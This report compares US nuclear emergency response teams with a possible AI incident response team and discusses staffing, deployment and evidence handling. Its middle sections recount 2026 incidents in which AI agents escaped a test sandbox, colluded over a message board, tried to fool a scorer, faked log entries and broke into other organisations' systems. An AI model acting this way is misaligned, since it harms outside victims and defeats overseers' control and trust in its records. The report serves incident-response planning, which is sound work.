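# US nuclear emergency response teams as a model for AI crisis response

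## What the nuclear emergency teams are and where they came from

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) is the US government's group of on-call specialists for nuclear and radiological emergencies. Its members search for stolen nuclear material, help disable suspected nuclear bombs, respond to accidents with US nuclear weapons, and measure contamination after a release of radioactive material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy (DOE), manages NEST. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere, mainly at DOE's national laboratories. In Michigan Public's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024), the reporter Geoff Brumfiel compares NEST to a volunteer fire department whose volunteers hold high-level security clearances.

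NEST's best-known component is the Radiological Assistance Program (RAP), whose regional teams are usually the first NNSA responders at a scene. RAP is sixteen years older than NEST and was created in response to a different concern. The history of the two programmes explains much about why the present arrangement works, and so about what anyone copying it for AI would need.

### The national laboratories

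A national laboratory is a research site that the US government owns and, in most cases, pays a contractor to run. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the land, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers.

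The government used contractors mainly because officials thought it was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientific talent. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not bind contractors, as Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress. DOE now sponsors 16 of the 41 FFRDCs. Their contracts run for up to five years at a time, but agencies can renew them repeatedly, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Federal procurement rules favour such long relationships, partly to help a laboratory attract good staff and respond quickly when its agency needs help. The laboratory also gets access to sensitive government data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to the agency. Gallo notes that some members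 of Congress doubt that agencies oversee the centres well.

A weapons scientist at Los Alamos therefore works for an institution that exists to serve the government, but is not a civil servant. DOE writes emergency duties into the laboratory's contract.

Nuclear weapons expertise is in these laboratories for two reasons. One is that after the war, Congress put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of nuclear weapons research and production instead of the military. Davis recounts the long debate behind that choice in *GOCO History in DOE*. The AEC took over the wartime bomb project in 1947, and DOE later inherited its laboratories. The armed forces hold finished weapons, but the people who know how a weapon works inside are mostly at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

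The other reason is secrecy. DOE restricts bomb-design information even among people with clearances. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) requires review and approval for any outside project at the laboratories that draws on design information for improvised nuclear devices, the crude bombs a terrorist group might build. A university physicist or a private security firm cannot simply take up the subject. A 1996 Senate committee review concluded that NEST "could not be duplicated by other organizations", because its scientific and field experience came from the weapons laboratories. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, both NNSA officials at the time, cite the review in their history of NEST for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023).

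Skill in measuring radiation has spread much further than skill in designing bombs. When RAP began, only a few specialists could find and identify a radioactive source. In the talk *Don't Mess with the NEST*, Livermore scientist Larson (2012) points out that many police officers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams now carry portable detectors that can tell a dangerous source from a harmless one.

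### RAP and the fear of accidents

RAP grew out of the spread of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Hospitals, factories and farms had begun to use radioactive materials, power reactors were being built, and trucks and trains were carrying more radioactive cargo around the country. The AEC expected accidents, and local officials had no means of dealing with them. According to the Department of Energy's anniversary history, *Radiological Assistance Program*, AEC staff drafted a Radiological Assistance Plan in 1957 and 1958, and the commission founded the programme on 10 June 1958. Its original tasks were radiation monitoring, help with decontamination, and medical advice.

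The AEC promised in the plan that its help would not "in any way abridge state and local police authority". RAP's first managers then went to each state governor and explained what help was available and how to request it. So from the start the states knew about RAP and had no reason to fear that it would take over.

RAP stayed with the AEC's successors and moved to the newly formed NNSA in 2000. It has nine regions, eight built around DOE laboratory sites and one around Washington. After the September 2001 attacks, RAP acquired better detectors and search training from NEST. It continued to respond to spills and also began helping law enforcement look for hidden radioactive material.

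### NEST and nuclear extortion

NEST grew out of nuclear blackmail threats. In 1970 officials in Orlando, Florida, received a demand for $1 million from someone who claimed to have a nuclear bomb. The letter included a drawing that an expert judged roughly accurate, and the city started to collect the cash before police traced the handwriting to a 14-year-old boy. Larson counts one more threat in each of the next three years, all hoaxes. In April 1974 Fred Jessen, a scientist at Livermore, decided that someone should prepare for a real one and set up a small programme, Warmspot, with a search van and some hand-carried detectors.

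The next month the FBI received a letter that threatened a nuclear explosion in Boston unless the writer got $200,000. William Chambers, a Los Alamos physicist, had to assemble a search team from scratch. The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and nobody had brought the power drills needed to fit radiation detectors into the rented vans. The team never entered the city. The FBI left a bag of fake money at the agreed place, no one collected it, and investigators concluded that the threat was a hoax.

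The country had the right physicists in 1974. What it lacked was any prior arrangement for getting them to a city with working equipment.

Tilden and Boyd write that President Gerald Ford was appalled, and NNSA today credits him with creating the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST). On 18 November 1974 Major General Ernest Graves, the AEC's head of military applications, sent a memo to the commission's Nevada office that made it responsible for finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and material and for responding to nuclear bomb threats. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, a collection of declassified records, treats that memo as the basis for what became NEST. The Nevada office drew people from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and their contractors, who kept their jobs in weapons design, diagnostics and other fields and agreed to deploy in a crisis. Larson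 dates the merger of Warmspot into NEST to November 1975, so the team took at least a year to form.

The government did not acknowledge NEST at first, and Congress learned of it only after three years. In 1977 officials released a short fact sheet to the press because they accepted that the team would have to work with local police and mayors, who needed to know it existed in order to cooperate.

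### From "Search" to "Support"

In 2002 the name changed to Nuclear Emergency Support Team. NNSA says in a brochure that "Support" was meant to emphasise partnership with other government departments, and Tilden and Boyd add that it fitted the team's role as a technical adviser. According to Larson, a reorganisation at the same time split the old team into three groups, for advice, search and disabling devices.

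The name then grew to cover much more. In 2004, according to the Department of Energy, NNSA's emergency response office ran seven separate radiological response "assets". *DOE O 153.1, Departmental Radiological Emergency Response Assets* (Bowman, 2007) still listed NEST alongside the others. Its replacement, *Departmental Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (Department of Energy, 2022), used NEST as the name for the whole. In a text from the 1990s, "NEST" therefore means the bomb-search team, while today it covers every DOE and NNSA function for nuclear and radiological emergencies, including RAP. On the fiftieth anniversary, NNSA (2024) put the number of assets and programmes within NEST at more than 20.

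NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation runs NEST. Under the Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), in force since August 2026, the head of that office designates a NEST Director, who can activate NEST and commands its members during exercises and operations. Members who travel to the scene form the Field Element, and the specialists who support them from their laboratories form the Home Team.

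These are the main teams, as described in NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*:

- Radiological Assistance Program (RAP): regional teams that assess a radiological incident on the spot and advise local officials how to protect people.
- Aerial Measuring System: aircraft with radiation detectors that map contamination in the air and on the ground.
- National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center: modellers who predict where the wind will carry a release.
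- Consequence Management Response Team: field staff who set up a shared monitoring centre, so that the agency in charge gets a single checked set of measurements.
- National Search Team: scientists and engineers who look for hidden nuclear devices, using detectors and intelligence leads.
- Joint Technical Operations Team: weapons specialists who advise the FBI and the military on a suspected device and help to make it safe.
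- Accident Response Group: experts on US nuclear weapons who go to accidents involving weapons in military custody.
- Disposition and Forensic Evidence Analysis Team: specialists who take a captured device apart and examine it for investigators.
- Detonation Assessment Program and DOE Forensics Operations: scientists who study debris and signals after a nuclear explosion to work out the bomb's design and where its material came from.
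- Radiation Emergency Assistance Center/Training Site (REAC/TS): a medical centre that advises doctors on radiation injuries and trains them to treat such injuries.

### Three kinds of work, and someone else in charge

NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* groups NEST's work under three missions. The first is countering weapons of mass destruction, which means finding a terrorist's nuclear or radiological device and disabling it before it goes off. This work is usually secret and requires people who understand bomb design. The second is responding to accidents with US nuclear weapons. This requires similar knowledge, but the designers are dealing with weapons of their own and have to judge whether a damaged warhead is safe to move. The third is protecting public health after a release of radioactive material. This depends on health physicists (specialists in radiation protection),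 weather modellers and doctors, and it is largely public because it involves advising people where they should or should not be.

NNSA does not always list the same missions for NEST. Its *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024) shows forensics, the tracing of nuclear material to its source, as a fourth mission. The 2026 order names weapon accidents, public health and forensics, but not counterterrorism, as the missions that statute assigns to NEST.

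In a terrorist case, NEST works under another agency. The FBI leads inside the United States under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and a 1982 agreement between departments put the State Department in charge abroad. The Federal Emergency Management Agency leads the federal response to a major release, and RAP may support it. Tilden and Boyd call NEST "fundamentally an advisory organ." Its scientists say what a device probably is, or how far a plume will travel, and an official with legal authority decides what to do.

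NEST's role is slightly more than advisory. Its members handle dangerous devices themselves, and the senior DOE or NNSA official at a scene may close off private or state land to protect nuclear material in DOE's custody and the secrets around it. But these powers are narrow, and NNSA has been handing some of this work to its partners. Since 2018 it has trained and equipped FBI teams in more than a dozen cities to disable a device themselves, with laboratory scientists guiding them remotely.

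### The question for AI

Could a government keep AI experts on call in the same way, ready to help when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm? The Future Society, an advocacy group that works on AI emergency planning, argues that AI has almost none of the established coordination channels that exist for nuclear threats. It also argues that laws requiring companies to report AI incidents do not amount to a plan for responding to them.

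The nuclear model may not fill that gap, because NEST was built around particular conditions. The government owned the laboratories, secrecy kept the knowledge inside them, and agencies such as the FBI already had the authority to act on scientific advice. Each part of the system depends on a condition like these. This report therefore applies the same test to staffing, deployment, remote analysis and training. A feature of the nuclear system *transfers* if the condition that makes it work there also holds for AI.

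DOE can call on a roster of the laboratory scientists who understand nuclear weapons best because they work at sites the government owns, under contracts the government writes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private firms that own their models and employ the people who built them. For a similar roster to work for AI, a government would need either comparable experts of its own or a dependable claim on the companies' staff, which it might establish by law or contract.

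## What an AI crisis would ask of a response team

NEST responds to physical dangers, so its work is to find a device, make it safe, or measure any radioactive material that has escaped. Planners had few comparable AI emergencies to learn from until the summer of 2026, when frontier developers began to disclose that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Those incidents give a fair idea of what an AI response team would have to do.

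### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It kept the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

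Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks got out of the sandbox, exchanged messages and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

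Hugging Face detected the attack itself and had help from outside forensic specialists, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It cut off the intruders on 13 July. The daily totals in its report add up to 17,613 separate actions, by Dubach's count. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, the company had told law enforcement and knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

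On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the test about five and a half hours later, by which time the agents had taken over more of OpenAI's research computers. The next day responders found Hugging Face log-in keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those keys and had found the same account in its own investigation. Until that call, each company had been investigating only part of the incident. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

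OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

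OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI ran the main investigation, and the security company CrowdStrike checked its key findings. OpenAI also let in three outside researchers: two from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, plus a copy of the main message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

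METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, often after recognising that it went beyond their assigned task.

The report also changed the explanation of what the agents seemed to want. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Fortune (2026) had described them in July as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a primary cause, but adds that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the correct answer because they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. A responder who assumed that the agents wanted only answers might have expected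 them to stop once they had some.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, but the investigators state that they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

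METR also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some choices in drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings, and the report is frank enough to make that believable. But its investigators were there at the invitation of the company they were investigating, whereas NEST's scientists work under an agency such as the FBI, which has its own authority to be on site.

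### The Medicare portal and other late warnings

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the Australian government learned of one from OpenAI. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles the country's public health payments. OpenAI reported this to the government on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI may have known for much less than 84 days, but by 10 September it had been investigating its agents for more than seven weeks and had already published its technical report on Hugging Face. The outside investigators had no reason to come across the Medicare case, because the period OpenAI set for their work began on 26 June.

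Other developers have also been slow to detect or confirm incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The article's writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the true number above 80, but this is his own tally and his company has an interest in the problem looking large.

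A town downwind of a radioactive release can detect it with its own instruments. An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered may notice nothing, or may see an intrusion with no sign of where it came from. It then depends on the agent's developer to find the intrusion in the developer's records and notify it.

### What the agencies leave to developers

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre, helped draft them. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

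The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to bound the task or keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If someone hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, according to the National Law Review.

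By these definitions, OpenAI probably had a control incident as early as May, about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, and certainly had one by 5 July. But the definitions are hard for a victim to apply. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe what the intruder had done but had no way of knowing what instructions the intruder had received.

Anthropic's incidents show that even a developer may struggle to tell an exercise from a real attack. TechFeed reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a route open. The models attacked real systems, treating them as part of the exercise. One continued after concluding that it had probably reached a real organisation.

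The ten practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* leave almost all the work to the organisation that runs the agents. It should limit what the agents can reach, monitor them, and protect the monitors from interference. After an incident, it should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. It should also save the model and its logs, replace stolen credentials, rebuild damaged systems, and warn the parties affected. Agents restart once the containment measures have passed a check and senior leadership judges the risk acceptable. Outside auditors may assess the controls. NIST, NSA and CISA receive reports, which are voluntary unless another law requires them.

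The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for "mature federal capacity" for AI incident response, as quoted in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), but the October practices mostly build capacity at the companies. They also do not define when an incident becomes an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for an emergency response to an AI that had escaped human control. The practices recommend severity scoring, but each company still decides how severe an incident must be to count as an emergency.

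There is good reason to let developers respond first, because they can shut their systems down. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A team that has to be called in can't act as quickly as an automatic shutdown. But OpenAI's decisions to let the test run in June and to restart on 7 July were matters of judgement, and it made the wrong choice both times despite having hours or days to decide.

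### Five tasks for an outside team

An outside team would therefore be most useful where the developer lacks information or has a stake in the answer. The 2026 cases point to five tasks: establish what happened, preserve the evidence, find other victims, advise on stopping the activity, and judge whether it can safely resume.

METR has proposed that outside investigators ask which models were involved in an incident, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether something in training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry could last weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the basic facts sooner. An emergency team would need the narrower inquiry to find out which model is responsible, whether copies of it are still running, what it is trying to do, and whether anyone told it to.

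A response team would need to be careful about whose analysis it trusts. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it gave much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. The October practices recommend that humans verify the key facts and that AI models from a different family cross-check them.

Preserving evidence can conflict with containing the danger. On 5 July OpenAI rightly saved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding the service. After the breach it deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not question the model behind most of the attack. Records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, agents had faked entries, always on a small scale. A team that arrived early could decide with the developer what to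 copy before anyone shut down or rebuilt a system. The data the team would need, and whether it could work remotely, depend on how developers keep their records.

An outside team might help most in the search for other victims, because no company can see another's logs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three organisations that its models had entered, according to TechFeed. OpenAI traced its agents to an account on another company's storage service and to a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Each developer searched only its own records. If a trusted body had taken Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July and asked every frontier developer to check for a match, OpenAI might have recognised its own systems before 20 July. That body could also set a deadline for telling victims, if it had the legal power.

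A response team advising a developer to stop the activity would also have to advise on how much to stop. OpenAI began to halt ExploitGym on the day of the July alert, but it did not report every workload of that model family shut down until 23 July, and on 29 July it found one more version still in use. Stopping a single machine may achieve little because an agent can work through many connected services at once, a difficulty workshop participants raised, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A specialist could tell the developer which related models to pause and which outside services to warn. Since the breach, OpenAI has said it will clarify who inside the company may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. An outside team would therefore be advising a company executive, unless the law designated someone else.

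A second opinion is most clearly justified when a developer decides whether to resume after a pause. The developer loses money and time while paused, but much of the risk of restarting too early falls on organisations like Hugging Face that have no say. Weapons designers at an accident make a similar decision when they judge whether a damaged warhead is safe to move, but they do not lose revenue if they decide it isn't. In July the repairs held for about a day. The October practices suggest replaying the original incident against the strengthened controls. This is a good test, and an outsider could watch it or run it.

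### Misuse and openly released models

All of this concerns agents that a developer was running itself. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not rule out a criminal using a commercial model, or someone with a downloaded copy. A response team would often have to start work without knowing which of these it faced, and the answer would affect whom it could work with.

An incident inside an AI developer resembles an accident with a US nuclear weapon in that the people who built the system are available and want it under control. The comparison is imperfect because a developer also has a product and a reputation to protect.

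Misuse by outsiders is closer to a terrorist case, in which the FBI leads and NEST advises. In August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens industrial controllers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). In such a case the model does what its user wants, so there is no control incident and perhaps no fault in the model to diagnose. If the attacker works through a developer's online service, the developer can close the account and search its usage records. Agencies and security companies already do the rest, which is ordinary cyber defence. AI specialists would advise on what the model could do next. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a single new part of its response guidance for both misuse and malfunction, but the two would be very different for a team in the field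 because only a malfunctioning agent has an operator who wants to help.

Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model (the numbers that make it up) and run a copy on their own machines. OpenAI could lock away its research model, but it expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Stopping the activity then means finding and stopping each operator separately, and there is no single decision about when to resume. Somani and colleagues add that users can modify such models with little oversight, so the version in an attack may differ from the one its developer tested.

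The nearest nuclear counterpart is NEST's public-health mission, in which responders map the spread of a release and advise the people in its path. An AI team could warn likely targets which flaws to fix and which credentials to replace. It could also study the original model without a company's permission, which METR could not do in July. Mapping the spread of copies would be much harder, because no detector shows who is running one.

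## Keeping laboratory scientists on call

Most people who respond to US nuclear emergencies spend the rest of the year doing another job. NNSA gives the example of a physical scientist at the Los Alamos Field Office who is also on call for RAP, and it describes many of NEST's experts as "volunteers or dual-hatted employees". Tilden and Boyd's *Nerds ninjas and neutrons* also mentions responders who aren't scientists, including pilots, former military personnel, and specialists in maintenance, logistics and communications.

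The arrangement gives the government far more expertise than it could keep in a full-time team that mostly sat waiting. But it depends on the scientists' regular employers, who have to release them at short notice and keep them prepared between emergencies. DOE therefore puts most of the obligations on the laboratories and lets scientists choose whether to volunteer.

### What a laboratory owes the team

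The current rules are in DOE Order 153.1B, which the Department of Energy approved on 5 August 2026. Each laboratory, plant or site that supports NEST must identify, train and maintain responders and their equipment as part of its normal readiness.

An attachment to the order requires each contractor that runs a laboratory to have a plan that includes the employees NEST may call on, and someone must be able to receive a notification at any hour. Responders need medical clearance and the qualifications that the NEST Director sets. Those eligible to go abroad must keep a valid passport and current immunisations. Anyone who might have access to nuclear weapons or related information needs a Q clearance (DOE's clearance for nuclear secrets) and "Sigma" access (which covers particular categories of weapons data).

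A contractor with a NEST team must take part in training and responses. It agrees the work with DOE in a written work authorisation statement and reports on what it has done and where it has fallen short.

The attachment binds a laboratory only to the extent that the laboratory's contract includes it, and an older version in the contract stays in force until DOE changes the contract. A laboratory's obligations to NEST in late 2026 therefore depend on which version its contract contains. The order is in effect, although DOE's published copy has the word "DRAFT" at the top of two of the attachment's three pages.

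A manager who lends a scientist to NEST for a week still has that week's work to finish, and gains little if the emergency goes well. Several of the rules address this problem. DOE tells its site managers and contractors to credit NEST service in annual performance reviews. Site managers must also exclude anything that happens during a NEST operation from the injury and security scores DOE uses to judge contractors. Otherwise, lending staff for dangerous work could lower a laboratory's score.

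DOE classes NEST members as "mission essential". Where possible, they keep working through lapses in government funding, safety stand-downs and other stoppages. Contractors can also ask the government to cover their liability when a deployment involves "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", but DOE has to review and approve each request.

The teams still need people to volunteer. Mike Sandvig joined the RAP team at Idaho National Laboratory in the late 1980s and was still a member three decades later. In the laboratory's *INL Radiological Assistance Program team celebrates program's 60th anniversary* (2019), he describes the work as public service and recalls the volunteers asking themselves, "Well, who else is going to do this?" Many of his teammates had learned radiation control in the nuclear Navy.

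Support from laboratory leaders probably helps too. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) 50th*, Hruby (2024) recalls that Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, thought NEST service was worthwhile and good for a scientist's career.

### How many people it takes

RAP has the clearest public numbers of any part of NEST, although the sources don't quite agree. *Regional Response Assets, DOE's Radiological Assistance Program* (Burke, 2022) gives a total of about 240 members in May 2022, and NNSA's March 2024 briefing gives about 305. Both list about 25 laboratory staff per region and a standard team size of eight.

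Burke's total is easy to reconstruct. Eight regions with 25 laboratory staff each make 200 people. He also lists five kinds of regional post, such as programme manager and equipment coordinator, and one person per post in each region would add 40, making 240. The match with his total may be partly luck, since a region can have more than one federal team leader and some of the coordinators may be among the 25.

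The later total of 305 is harder to explain. Burke's organisation chart shows eight RAP regions and places the team for the Washington area under the search programme. Adding a ninth region of the same size would raise his total to about 270, still about 35 short. RAP may have grown between the two briefings, or NNSA may have counted more people the second time without changing the regional figure.

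Idaho's account fits the regional figure well. In 2019 each region had at least three teams of eight, or 24 people. Even a volunteer team needs a few people whose main job is to keep it ready. Idaho's region, which covered five states, had three full-time staff who looked after operations, equipment, and training and outreach, and the rest were volunteers.

In its anniversary article, NNSA thanks "thousands" of responders over the years but does not give a headcount for NEST as a whole. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a budget request to Congress, shows $281.7 million for NEST in fiscal year 2025 and $268.0 million in 2026, with $321.4 million requested for 2027.

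That budget line doesn't match the NEST umbrella exactly. It includes training and equipment for FBI teams, while nuclear forensics and the study of terrorist bomb designs have their own lines. The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, which manages all of this, received $498.3 million in 2026. Dividing any of these sums by the number of responders would give a misleading cost per person, because much of the money pays for equipment, facilities and research.

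DOE needs only a small fraction of its scientists to volunteer. NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites employ about 60,000 people, according to DOE, so RAP's 305 members would be about one in 200 if they all worked there. The true share is lower because RAP also recruits at laboratories outside NNSA, such as Idaho. Contractors employ nearly all of these people. In 2024 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only about 1,800 federal staff at NNSA, and the agency was struggling to recruit and keep them.

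The workload also has to be light enough to combine with another job. Hruby said she tracked "nearly weekly deployments" of RAP teams. If each one took a full team of eight, 52 deployments a year would require 416 individual call-outs, or between one and two for each of 305 members. Many deployments probably need fewer people.

Planned events add a lot to the teams' workload. Security for sports events, graduations and political conventions made up most of the Idaho team's work in 2019. According to NNSA's *NEST* (2026), members supported the World Cup in 11 US cities over several weeks in the summer of 2026, often while colleagues covered other large events.

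DOE postponed some NEST training in fiscal year 2026 and does not expect to restore full readiness until spring 2027, the middle of the next fiscal year. DOE's budget request does not explain the delay, though the NEST budget line had fallen by almost $14 million. A volunteer team can apparently keep answering calls for some time after its preparation starts to slip.

### A roster for AI

An invented example shows how large an AI roster might have to be. Suppose a team has eight seats, like a RAP team, and each member is on call one week in five. Eight people must be on call every week, so the roster needs five groups of eight, or 40 qualified people. If a fifth of the members are ill, on leave or otherwise unavailable at any time, 40 people yield only 32. The roster then needs 50, because four-fifths of 50 is 40:

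people needed = seats × weeks in the rota ÷ share available = 8 × 5 ÷ 0.8 = 50

A RAP region has about half that number. If a region with 25 laboratory staff kept a full team of eight ready at all times, each person would be on call about one week in three. RAP can manage with fewer people per region because the regions support one another. Burke shows additional RAP teams and a "Reserve Corps" joining the response to a large incident.

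The figure of 50 holds only if any member can fill any seat. An AI team might need one person who can trace an intrusion through computer logs and another who understands how training shapes an agent's behaviour. If all eight seats required different skills, each would need 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 people, rounded up to seven, and the total would rise to 56. Three seats for specialists in the internal systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one for each company, would together take 21 people.

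Overlapping incidents would raise the number again, because a team sent to one would not be free for the next. Two full teams on call would need about 100 people. By comparison, the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, employed just over 100 experts of all kinds in 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

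A roster of 50 is still small compared with the AI workforce, but it is hard to find 50 people who have the right skills, can leave their jobs at short notice and can give advice that the government trusts.

### Whose daily work maintains the skill

The nuclear roster is affordable because members get most of their expertise from their ordinary jobs. NNSA explains that NEST's Detonation Assessment Program uses laboratory scientists who already specialise in bomb design and the physics of nuclear explosions. A health physicist who checks a laboratory for contamination every week uses much the same knowledge after a spill on a motorway. NEST can then concentrate its training on working in the field.

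Even nuclear skills fade when nobody uses them. In its 2027 request, the Department of Energy plans a pilot scheme to pass on knowledge of uranium conversion, a step in making nuclear fuel and weapons material, "before the permanent loss of critical expertise". The volunteer model can work for AI only if some people use the skills an AI emergency requires in their ordinary work, and the government can call on them.

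The national laboratories already do some relevant work. A DOE office wants to develop and retain nuclear experts who can evaluate what information frontier AI models can provide about nuclear and radiological weapons. It also studies how AI tools might help an adversary get around existing information security. If a new model gave useful instructions for a bomb, these experts would be the right people to call, since few others could recognise a correct answer or would be allowed to discuss it.

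That work would be much less help in a case like the Hugging Face breach. Someone who can judge a model's knowledge of bomb design may not be able to explain why hundreds of agents left their assigned task and attacked another company. An investigator would need experience with how agents use tools, how they exploit a scoring system, and what can and can't be learned from their recorded reasoning. DOE does not list this kind of work among the programmes that support NEST.

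Frontier developers have the most technical expertise in advanced AI, which Egan and colleagues argue is concentrated in a handful of companies. Their staff train new models, run large numbers of agents and repair the systems. But this experience did not ensure good judgement in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the ExploitGym test two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

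The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the best evidence that suitable people also exist outside the developers. The investigators test and study AI models daily, much as a health physicist handles radioactive material, and they corrected a common account of what the agents were trying to do. But they relied on OpenAI for records and did not assess its safeguards, so the inquiry is weak evidence that outsiders could have advised on a restart.

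The answer therefore depends on the AI response team's task. Preserving evidence and searching for other victims are close to ordinary cyber defence, which security companies and government agencies practise every day. Independent testers can work out what the agents did and why if they get the records quickly. The developer's own engineers have to give most of the advice on which machines and services to shut down, because an outsider would first need to learn how the company's systems fit together.

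AI expertise also goes out of date quickly, whereas the physics of a nuclear explosion does not change and US weapons stay in service for decades. Before the July breach, outside testers would have had little chance to study the unreleased research model involved. A laboratory scientist could stay current only with regular access to new models, preferably before release. An agreement to provide that access would help the roster more than an occasional training course.

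Volunteers from AI companies would be hardest to borrow in the weeks when the government most wanted them. A bomb threat in Boston doesn't create an emergency at Los Alamos, so the laboratory can spare its designers. But when an AI agent escapes its limits, its developer needs its best engineers. Rival companies may need theirs too, as Anthropic did when it searched its past test runs. A roster that relied on company volunteers would need to draw on several companies and include people who work for none of them.

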